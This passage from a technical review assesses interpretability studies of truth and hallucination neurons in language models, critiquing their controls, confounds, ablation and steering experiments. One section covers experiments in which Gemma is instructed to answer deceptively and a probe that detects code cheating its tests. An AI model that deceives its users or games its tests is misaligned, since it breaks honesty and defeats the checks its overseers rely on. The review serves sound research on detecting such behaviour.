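|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag data-to-text | 0.712 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 |

Each detector scores higher overall than on any single task, which is only possible because the overall score also reflects differences between tasks. ReDeEP did worse than guessing on data-to-text, the task with the most hallucinations.

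The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise these prompts from the last layer's activations, and it was always right. The detectors could therefore have used this information, but the result doesn't show that they did. The logistic regression still performed somewhat better than chance within every task. When it was trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance.

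A neuron that responds to JSON would rank near the top on the pooled data. To avoid this, a researcher can compute each neuron's AUROC within each task and average the results. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on features of the training set, and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used to train or tune it. They point out that measures of a model's uncertainty correlate with the length of its response, so one of the simple rules should use response length.

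Pooling data across domains can also hide a real signal. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* uses synthetic responses that vary correctness, confidence, relevance, coherence and completeness separately. Different measures of the model's hidden states were sensitive to different properties, and many of these measures shifted between domains such as mathematics and history. A simple normalisation to reduce these shifts raised AUROC by up to 34 points on mixed data. A neuron whose average activation differs between domains could therefore rank low on pooled data even if it separates right from wrong answers within every domain.

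### Control tasks with arbitrary labels

All the tests above require the researcher to suspect a particular correlate. A control task, such as Antverg and Belinkov's with random word labels, instead measures how well the classifier can do by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method, using random part-of-speech tags and hidden states from ELMo, a recurrent language model.

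| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so high accuracy with that layer is much weaker evidence of what the hidden states represent.

For a truth classifier, the equivalent is to give each city a random label and attach it to every statement about that city, true or false. The classifier trains on some statements about each city and is tested on others about the same cities. If it does well, it can recognise individual cities and remember their labels. It could then score well on the real labels if some cities appear mostly in true statements. Shuffling the labels statement by statement would not reveal this, because the label of one statement would not help predict the label of another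 about the same city.

Control tasks can't detect a correlate of truth such as text probability, because random labels are unrelated to it. Another limitation is that accuracy on the random labels depends on the activations as well as the classifier. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy on real tags than the first but higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the classifier alone.

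When the concern is a specific correlate, a better control is to shuffle the real labels among examples that share the same value of that correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for classifiers that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a classifier could do well from position alone. Shuffling the labels within each position preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 classifiers in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

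On RAGTruth, the corresponding control is to shuffle the labels within each task. The rule that flags data-to-text responses would still score 0.712 on the shuffled labels, so it would do no better on the real ones, and neither would a neuron that responds only to JSON. For a continuous correlate such as length, the researcher can group responses into narrow bands and shuffle the labels within each band.

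### Transfer across six domains

Another approach is to test a classifier on a different kind of question, where the correlates are probably different too. Vaddi and Vaddi did this for hallucination neurons, using five instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-3B, Nemotron-Mini-4B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of six domains:

- General: trivia questions with free-form answers.
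- Legal: choosing the correct holding of a court case from five options.
- Financial: classifying the sentiment of financial text into three categories.
- Science: school science questions with four options.
- Moral: a two-way judgement about everyday behaviour.
- Code: a two-way judgement about whether code is vulnerable.

For each model and domain, they labelled the model's answers as right or wrong and trained an L1 classifier on all feed-forward neurons. They measured each neuron by multiplying its activation by the length of its output vector. They call this measure CETT, although it omits the usual division by the layer's output. They chose the penalty strength by cross-validation within the training domain, then tested every classifier on all six domains. The table shows the average AUROC over the five models.

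| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
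| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average was 0.783 within a domain (95% interval 0.742 to 0.821) and 0.563 across domains (0.545 to 0.581). Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of 28% of the classifier's discriminative power. The loss is 78% when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing. The drop from within-domain to cross-domain scores was between 0.16 and 0.29 in every model. Leaving out the code domain, where the classifiers barely worked to begin with, gives averages of 0.823 and 0.590, so code does not explain the drop.

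They ran several statistical checks:

- Shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).
- Shuffling the right and wrong labels tested each classifier separately, but with only 20 shuffles. The smallest p-value this can support is 1/21, or about 0.048, although the paper prints most of them as .000.
- Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the average within-domain AUROC slightly, to 0.806. In 6 of the 30 combinations of model and domain, the responses were the same as without the prompt.

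The detection experiments had no comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

The overall failure to transfer is convincing, but the individual scores are less reliable because some test sets were small. They ranged from 26 responses, for Llama on moral questions, to 264. Even if those 26 were evenly split between right and wrong, the AUROC of a classifier that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.115. This noise may be why Llama's general classifier scored 0.876 on moral questions, while the classifier trained on moral questions scored 0.805. The paper also reports two different within-domain AUROCs for Llama on financial questions, 0.890 in one table and 0.662 in another.

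Legal and science questions transferred best to each other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both involve structured logical reasoning. The most obvious alternative explanation is answer format, since these are the only two domains with lettered multiple-choice options. Giving the models the same science questions without options would help decide between the two explanations.

Some classifiers did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as active interference, in which neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the classifier detects which answer the model gave. If most of a model's errors on code are wrong "yes" answers and most of its errors on moral questions are wrong "no" answers, a neuron that is active for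 "yes" would predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions. Computing the AUROC separately for "yes" and "no" answers would test this.

### One encoding of truth or several

A neuron that fails to transfer to other topics may still follow truth in its own topic, rather than an artefact. For example, a model might use one set of neurons to check cities against countries and another to check chemical elements against their symbols, with neither set useful for the other task. *Truth is Universal* offers some support for this. After it removed its two directions from the activations, a classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The remaining signal was specific to cities, but it could have been either truth or something correlated with truth in that topic.

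A neuron may separate true from false statements about cities but fail on chemical elements. Running the controls on the city statements alone shows whether it follows truth in a limited domain or doesn't follow truth at all. It follows truth about cities if it still separates the statements when they are negated and matched for probability and familiarity.

A researcher can also test the choice of neurons separately from their weights by keeping the neurons selected in one domain and refitting only their weights in another. If accuracy recovers, the same neurons carry information in both domains but combine differently. Vaddi and Vaddi claim that the neurons are specific to a domain, but their results show only that the classifiers are, because they did not run this test. Overlap between neuron lists is not a substitute for it, since Cavus and colleagues' question-answering classifiers transferred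 to some extent even when their lists had no neurons in common.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect at least one signal shared by many topics. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that notices a false claim can then expect more of them, which helps it predict the rest of the text. In a corpus of news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. (These labels concern whether an event happened, so many of them may mark events that the article itself denies, which makes this fairly indirect evidence.)

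They then trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with their nationality. Both facts are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are filled in at random. Knowing whether the first fact is correct reduces the average loss on the second by up to

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

which is 1 bit when ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99. The models first memorised the facts. Later in training, a linear classifier could separate true from false sequences by their hidden states.

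In the simplest version of the model, the signal comes from cancellation. The subject "capital of France" adds a prediction of "Paris" to the residual stream, and the token "Paris" subtracts it. If the text has "Rome" instead, both terms remain, and the vector is longer. The model then divides the vector by its length, so the other coordinates end up smaller when the fact is false. Suppose one coordinate is always 1, and four others are 0 for a true fact and ±1 for a false one. After the division, the first coordinate is 1 for the true fact and 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the false one.

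In this model, the leftover coordinates differ from fact to fact, so none of them would rank high. The constant coordinate carries no information about truth until normalisation, after which it follows truth perfectly. If real models work similarly, which coordinates rank highest could depend on whether the researcher recorded activations before or after normalisation.

Ravfogel and colleagues define "true" as the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. A neuron that carries this signal would respond to a widely repeated misconception as it does to true statements. A suitable test would use misconceptions that the model labels false when asked directly. A neuron that follows truth should respond to these as it does to other false statements.

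## Testing whether the language model uses the top neurons

A neuron can pass every test in the previous section and still have no effect on the model's answers, like neuron C in the toy example. To find out whether the model uses a neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the answers change. The result is hard to interpret because almost any large enough disturbance changes some answers.

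### Designing the intervention

A good test has five steps:

1. Split the statements into two halves, keeping each true statement with its false counterpart, and rank the neurons on the first half.
2. Write down which way the answers should move if the model uses the top neurons.
3. On the second half, replace the activations of the top neurons and record the answers.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random sets of neurons from the same layers and with similar activation sizes.
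5. Check that the model can still do unrelated tasks, including some with the same answer format.

For a model that answers TRUE or FALSE, the most sensitive measure is the margin, logit(TRUE) − logit(FALSE). A logit is the score a token gets before the model converts scores to probabilities. An answer flips only when the margin changes sign, so an intervention that lowers every margin by 1 flips only the answers whose margin was between 0 and 1.

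The direction to predict in step 2 depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the margin.

| Replacement | Change in margin, true statements | Change in margin, false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −4 |
| The neuron's mean, 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Its activation on the matched statement with the other label | −2 | +2 |

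Zeroing removes the constant part of the activation along with the part that varies with truth, so it pushes every answer towards FALSE, which lowers accuracy on true statements but can raise it on false ones. The other two replacements push the model towards the wrong answer on both kinds of statement. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy can't distinguish these patterns from general damage to the model.

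Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama point out in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that ablation removes information and can also put the network into a state it never normally reaches, and that both do harm. They replaced the activations of half the attention neurons in Mistral 7B and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy fell from 60% to 50% when they used each neuron's mean, 48% when they used zero, and 51% when they used the neuron's most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% when they used activations resampled from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Those inputs look nothing like ordinary text, so the result isn't evidence against resampling from a similar statement. Zero and the mean gave similar results because the activations of most attention neurons centre on zero, which may not be true of many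 feed-forward neurons.

### Why redundancy can hide a neuron the model uses

Suppose ten neurons each have activation +1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and the model's margin is their sum. Zeroing one neuron lowers the margin on a true statement from 10 to 9, which doesn't change the answer. Zeroing the neurons one at a time and counting changed answers would therefore suggest that the model uses none of them, although together they determine every answer. Measuring the change in margin would reveal each neuron's effect. But if the margin were instead the largest of the ten activations, as in the earlier max(x₁, x₂) example, zeroing one neuron wouldn't change even the margin on true statements.

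*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an example from grammar in which ablating a single readable unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about a tenth of a percent in probability, because training had spread the same feature over many units. The paper recommends ablating directions instead. Projecting a direction out of the activations removes the feature from all units at once, but it doesn't identify which units matter.

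Shifting a neuron's value by a large amount can also change the output when zeroing the neuron doesn't. In multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons without changing the output. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the top 50 neurons in their Probeless ranking changed 1% of predictions, none of them as intended. Shifting the same 50 towards the other gender's average, by up to eight times the difference between the two averages, changed 49%, most of them as intended. In the ten-neuron example, a shift of eight times the difference takes one neuron from +1 to −15 and the sum from 10 to −6, so the answer flips. This shows that the model responds to the neuron, but −15 is far outside the neuron's normal range, so it doesn't show that the model's ordinary answers depend on it.

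Researchers can ablate progressively larger sets of neurons to reduce the risk of missing ones the model uses. If the effect appears only once a set reaches a certain size, the neurons in it probably compensate for one another.

### Truth Neurons: attributing the model's own answers

Li and colleagues did without a classifier and looked for neurons that support the model's correct answers. They used a version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer, and selected neurons from both attention and feed-forward layers:

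1. Label the two answers A and B in random order, ask the model for the letter of the correct one, and keep only the questions it gets right.
2. Use integrated gradients to measure how much each neuron adds to the probability of the correct letter and how much it adds to that of the wrong letter. Subtract the second from the first.
3. Keep the neurons that reach at least t% of the largest value on an example, and that do so on at least 40% of examples.
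4. On the other half of the data, test whether each remaining neuron's average difference is above zero, with a correction for the number of tests.

They then set the selected neurons to zero. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last two columns give accuracy before and after this step on two other tests. One is a two-option version of TriviaQA, and the other is MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

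| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA, unchanged | Random neurons zeroed | Selected neurons zeroed | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
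| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Zeroing 37 top neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 19 points, while zeroing 37 random ones barely changed it. Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode truthfulness in general and that suppressing them leads the models to give untruthful answers.

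The accuracies support a weaker conclusion. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, and OLMo-2-7B started at 50.8%, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. The questions it "got right" in step 1 may mostly have been lucky guesses, so it is unclear what its 655 neurons have in common. Its drop of 1.4 points passed a significance test, but the ten repetitions behind the test differed only in the order of the answers, so the test doesn't show that the drop would recur on new questions. Three other models fell to about 50%, which suggests that they stopped distinguishing between the two answers rather than started choosing false ones more often. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell clearly below 50%. It may have chosen misconceptions more often, or sometimes replied with neither letter.

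The procedure also made a drop likely. Li and colleagues set the threshold t to 20%, then adjusted it by hand for each model until suppression made a noticeable difference while the model could still follow instructions. The final values ranged from 1% to 25%. Splitting the data into halves doesn't protect against this, because they tuned t using the outcome itself.

The random neurons were also a weak control, because Li and colleagues drew them uniformly, without matching activation size, while integrated gradients tends to pick neurons with large activations.

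A more basic problem is that only the questions the model gets right are kept. On these questions, the correct letter is always the one the model chooses. A neuron that strengthens whichever letter is ahead would therefore score as a truth neuron on every question, and so would one that helps match an answer to its letter. A neuron that always favours A would not, because the random order of the answers cancels out its effect. Computing the same attributions on questions the model gets wrong would distinguish neurons that follow truth from those that reinforce the model's choice, since the former should still support the correct letter while the latter would support the wrong one.

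The MMLU results are another reason to suspect that suppression disrupts answer selection. It lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered its TriviaQA score by only 0.6 points. Losing the ability to recognise true answers should have lowered both. Perhaps the 655 neurons include some that the model needs for choosing among four letters. Li and colleagues don't report the effect of suppressing random neurons on either test, so the suppression may also have damaged the model more generally.

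In the two largest models, suppressing the selected neurons lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 9 to 11 points, so the effect isn't limited to the questions used to select them. The experiments are reasonable evidence that most of these models use the selected neurons when they answer questions with lettered options. They don't establish whether the neurons do anything specific to truth.

### Features shared by a truth classifier and the model

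Tiwari and colleagues compared a truth classifier's ranking of features with a ranking based on the model's output. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and decomposed the residual stream at layer 20 into 16,384 SAE features. For the classifier's ranking, they sorted features by |w · d_i|, the alignment between the classifier's weights w and the feature's direction d_i. For the output-based ranking, they sorted features by how sensitive the True/False margin was to each feature's activation, measured by the average size of the gradient.

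The two lists shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. Two random lists of 100 would share 0.6 features on average. So the rankings are related, but most of the features that the classifier weights heavily are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

To ablate a feature, they subtracted its activation times its direction, f_i d_i, from the residual stream. Ablating 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that were only on the classifier's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and classifier-only features narrowed when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, classifier-only features 8.5% and random features 1.0%.

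The next table compares sets of 16 features chosen in different ways. The last column is the relative change in the classifier's own score.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the classifier's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the classifier | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
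| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The set in the first row accounts for activation size. The classifier's score is approximately the sum of f_i(w · d_i) over all features, so ablating feature i changes the score by its activation f_i times its alignment w · d_i. Ranking by alignment alone can put a barely active feature first, the same mistake as ranking neurons by weight without multiplying by their standard deviation. To avoid this, Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask that reproduces the classifier's score from as few features as possible. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 features were also among the 16 most aligned.

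Removing the classifier's entire direction from the residual stream flipped 18.1% of answers, so the 16 features from the mask account for nearly all of that effect. The method that chose them used the classifier and the activations but no information about the model's output. The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, therefore suggests a wider gap than this result supports. A ranking by contribution was a good guide to what the model used in this case, and the ranking that failed was the one by alignment alone. (They trained the mask on the full set of deceptive-prompt activations and report no held-out result for it.)

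The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the differences. Ablating the 16 most aligned features flipped half as many answers as ablating the shared set, even though it removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set.

Most flips went from "True" to "False". On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Feature activations are never negative, so ablating a feature that supports "True" can only lower the margin, as zeroing does in the earlier example. Tiwari and colleagues' explanation is similar, that the ablation withdraws evidence for "True". Another, simpler reason for the imbalance is that the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, which left few "False" answers to flip. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

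The flips did not make the model more honest. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which means about 74 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 16 did the reverse. Most flips were therefore on true statements that the model had called true. We would expect this if the features are more active on true statements, because removing them then takes away more activation. But the instruction to deceive may also have brought the margins on true statements closer to zero, which would make those answers easier to flip.

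The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were ablated and fell to 10% when all 126 were. Both rankings ignore sign, so the shared set mixes features that support "True" with features that support "False", and ablating the last 30 cancelled much of the effect of ablating the first 96. Separating features by sign before the ablation would avoid this.

The check on general ability was weak. Every output was still "True" or "False", but a model that answered "False" to everything would also have passed. The next-token distribution changed by only 0.11 nats on average, but Tiwari and colleagues measured this on the same kind of prompt. They acknowledge that nearly all their evidence comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

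Ablating SAE features makes sense only if the autoencoder preserves the information the classifier uses. Tiwari and colleagues' second case was a classifier that detects code that cheats on its tests. The autoencoder's reconstructions of Qwen3-8B's activations kept only 26% of this classifier's score. Ablating 50 features changed 33% of its classifications on the reconstructed activations but only 2% on the real ones. Tiwari and colleagues did not pursue this case further.

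### Steering neurons that predict wrong medical answers

The two studies above found sets of neurons with a clear effect on answers. Vankadaru and colleagues found no clear effect for neurons that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is wrong. They first tested whether the choice of neurons mattered for detecting wrong answers by training classifiers on 500 randomly chosen neurons from layers of 11,008 or 14,336.

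The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the AUROC of a rule that ignores the model's activations and scores each question by the error rate of the dataset it came from.

| Model | Best classifier | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
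| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Classifiers trained on random neurons did almost as well as the best classifier in every model. An L1 classifier kept between 1,600 and 3,800 neurons, far more than the 35 or so that Gao and colleagues selected in Gemma. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry the same information about errors.

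For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, much of this information may only be about which dataset a question came from. The questions came from four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong but only 5% of a set of automatically generated ones. As with RAGTruth, a classifier can score well on the pooled questions by identifying their dataset, and a few hundred random neurons are probably enough for that. Within the two exam datasets, Meditron's classifier had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.56, and PMC-LLaMA's were similar. Llama-3.1-8B's were 0.85 and 0.78, so its activations do carry information about errors. Comparing selected with random neurons within each dataset would show whether that information is spread just as widely across neurons.

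Vankadaru and colleagues also compared the top 50 neurons at the end of the prompt with the top 50 at the first generated token. On average the lists shared between 0.4 and 3 neurons, only slightly more than random lists would. Yet the activations of the top 500 neurons at the two positions grouped the questions in much the same way, with a similarity of 0.86 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. They interpret this as one signal carried by different neurons at each position. Differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern.

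They chose neurons and directions using 80% of the questions, then steered the model on the remaining 20% by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations at one layer. The controls included random neurons, unrelated directions and a strength of zero. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger steering did not make correct answers detectably more or less likely, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls.

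The interval is consistent with a small advantage for the selected neurons, but a large one is unlikely under these conditions. The conditions were narrow. Vankadaru and colleagues steered mainly at the layer with the best detection, where later layers could compensate. They acknowledge that steering several layers or a larger subspace might work. Some comparisons also had little statistical power. In the generated dataset, the 20% test split contained about 18 wrong answers for Llama and about 45 each for BioMistral and Meditron.

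Steering had little effect on any of these models, whichever neurons it targeted, so the method itself may have been too weak. A positive control would show whether it was. For example, steering towards a particular answer letter, at the same layer and strength, should change many answers if the method works.

Even an effective method might not have raised accuracy. High activation in a neuron that responds to unfamiliar subjects predicts that the model will answer incorrectly, but reducing that activation doesn't give the model the missing fact. Such a neuron may affect whether the model hedges or declines to answer, which accuracy doesn't measure.

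### The claim that nine units carry most of a decision

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that a few units can matter a great deal. They studied three models that answer questions about images. For one of them, LLaVA-1.5, they trained an L1 classifier on the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates of layer 31 to predict whether the model's answer was correct. According to a figure caption, nine units account for 61.4% of "decision capacity", a term the paper doesn't define, and ablating single units lowered accuracy by an average of 30.1%.

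The ablation results elsewhere in the paper contradict the caption:

| Coordinates changed in LLaVA-1.5 | Accuracy on all 200 questions | Accuracy on object identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Coordinate 1512 alone, set to ±100 | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Top five | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random ones | 54.5% | 100.0% |

According to the text, ablating any one of the top five neurons changed accuracy by at most half a point. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same ablations and concludes that no single neuron is a bottleneck. The published results therefore provide no support for the claim about nine units.

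The remaining evidence is the drop in accuracy from ablating the top five neurons together. A fall of 2.0 points on 200 questions is a net loss of four correct answers. If all four were on object identification questions, there would have been 48 such questions, since 44 out of 48 is 91.7%. Even if no wrong answer became right, so that only four answers changed, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125.

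Mann and colleagues contrast LLaVA with the other two models, whose accuracy hardly fell after much larger ablations. Removing 1,000 of PaliGemma's 2,048 coordinates at layer 15 lowered accuracy by 1 point, and removing 2,000 of Qwen2-VL's 3,584 at layer 25 didn't lower it at all. The researchers attribute the contrast to differences in how the models combine images with text. But layer 31 is LLaVA's last, so no later layer could compensate for the ablation, whereas the other two models had layers left. Qwen2-VL's accuracy was also only 55% before the ablation, which is close to guessing if the questions were yes-or-no. Ablating half of LLaVA's coordinates at an earlier layer would have been a fairer comparison.

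The top five coordinates might differ from random ones because they include coordinates with unusually large activations. Coordinate 1512 was higher by 27.2 on average when LLaVA was right, while the next three differed by only about 3. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in two coordinates of LLaMA-2-7B, the model LLaVA's language component is based on, and 1512 isn't one of them. But they also found ten other coordinates, called outlier features, that are large at many tokens and layers rather than at a few tokens. According to *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the same coordinates are outliers whatever the input.

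How informative a difference of 27.2 is depends on how much the coordinate varies. If activations are normally distributed, it would give an AUROC of about 0.97 with a standard deviation of 10, but only about 0.58 with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier fitted to raw activations also favours coordinates with a wide range. Five random coordinates would mostly have small activations, which alone could explain why ablating them did nothing. Ablating five unselected coordinates with equally large activations would test this. The claim about single units remains unsupported regardless of activation size, because setting coordinate 1512 to extreme values changed no answers.

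*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) offers better-controlled evidence that a small group of neurons can matter. It selects the top 1% of neurons for each of four vision-language tasks and compares ablating groups of them with ablating random groups of the same size. It concludes that a small subset of neurons contributes disproportionately to performance. However, it tests performance on whole tasks rather than anything specific to truth.

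### Comparing the four designs

The table sets the four main studies against the steps of a good test.

| | Li and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues | Vankadaru and colleagues | Mann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Attention and feed-forward neurons | SAE features | Feed-forward neurons and directions | Residual-stream coordinates |
| Separate data for selection and test | In part; thresholds tuned on the outcome | Yes, in one check | Yes | Not stated for the ablations |
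| Random units matched for activation size | No | No, but they report the size of the disturbance | Not stated | No |
| Test of general ability | MMLU, on which three models lost 7 to 23 points | Output format and next-token distribution | None reported | None reported |
| Predicted result | Lower accuracy | More flips from features on both lists | Fewer wrong answers | Lower accuracy |

Tiwari and colleagues' design supports the strongest conclusion, that Gemma's "True" and "False" answers depend on particular features that also contribute to a truth classifier's score. Li and colleagues show that zeroing certain neurons disrupts multiple-choice answering, but not that those neurons contribute information about truth. Vankadaru and colleagues can rule out a large effect of one kind of steering, but the models may still use the neurons in some other way. The LLaVA ablations are too small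 and inconsistent to settle anything about concentration.

None of the four papers ablated the feed-forward neurons weighted highest by a classifier trained on true and false statements and compared the effect with that of ablating equally active random neurons. The scaling experiments on H-Neurons come closest, but those neurons predict wrong answers, and the experiments measured the effect on compliance.

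The positive result for Gemma and the null result for the medical models may both be correct, because the classifiers' labels relate differently to the models' answers. Tiwari and colleagues' classifier separates true from false statements, and their model answers "True" or "False", so a feature that represents truth could directly affect the answer. The medical classifiers predict whether an answer is wrong, and the wrong answer may be option A on one question and option C on the next. A fixed shift in a few neurons can favour "True" on every statement, but it can favour the correct option on every question only if the model already has that option available and later layers use the shift to select it.
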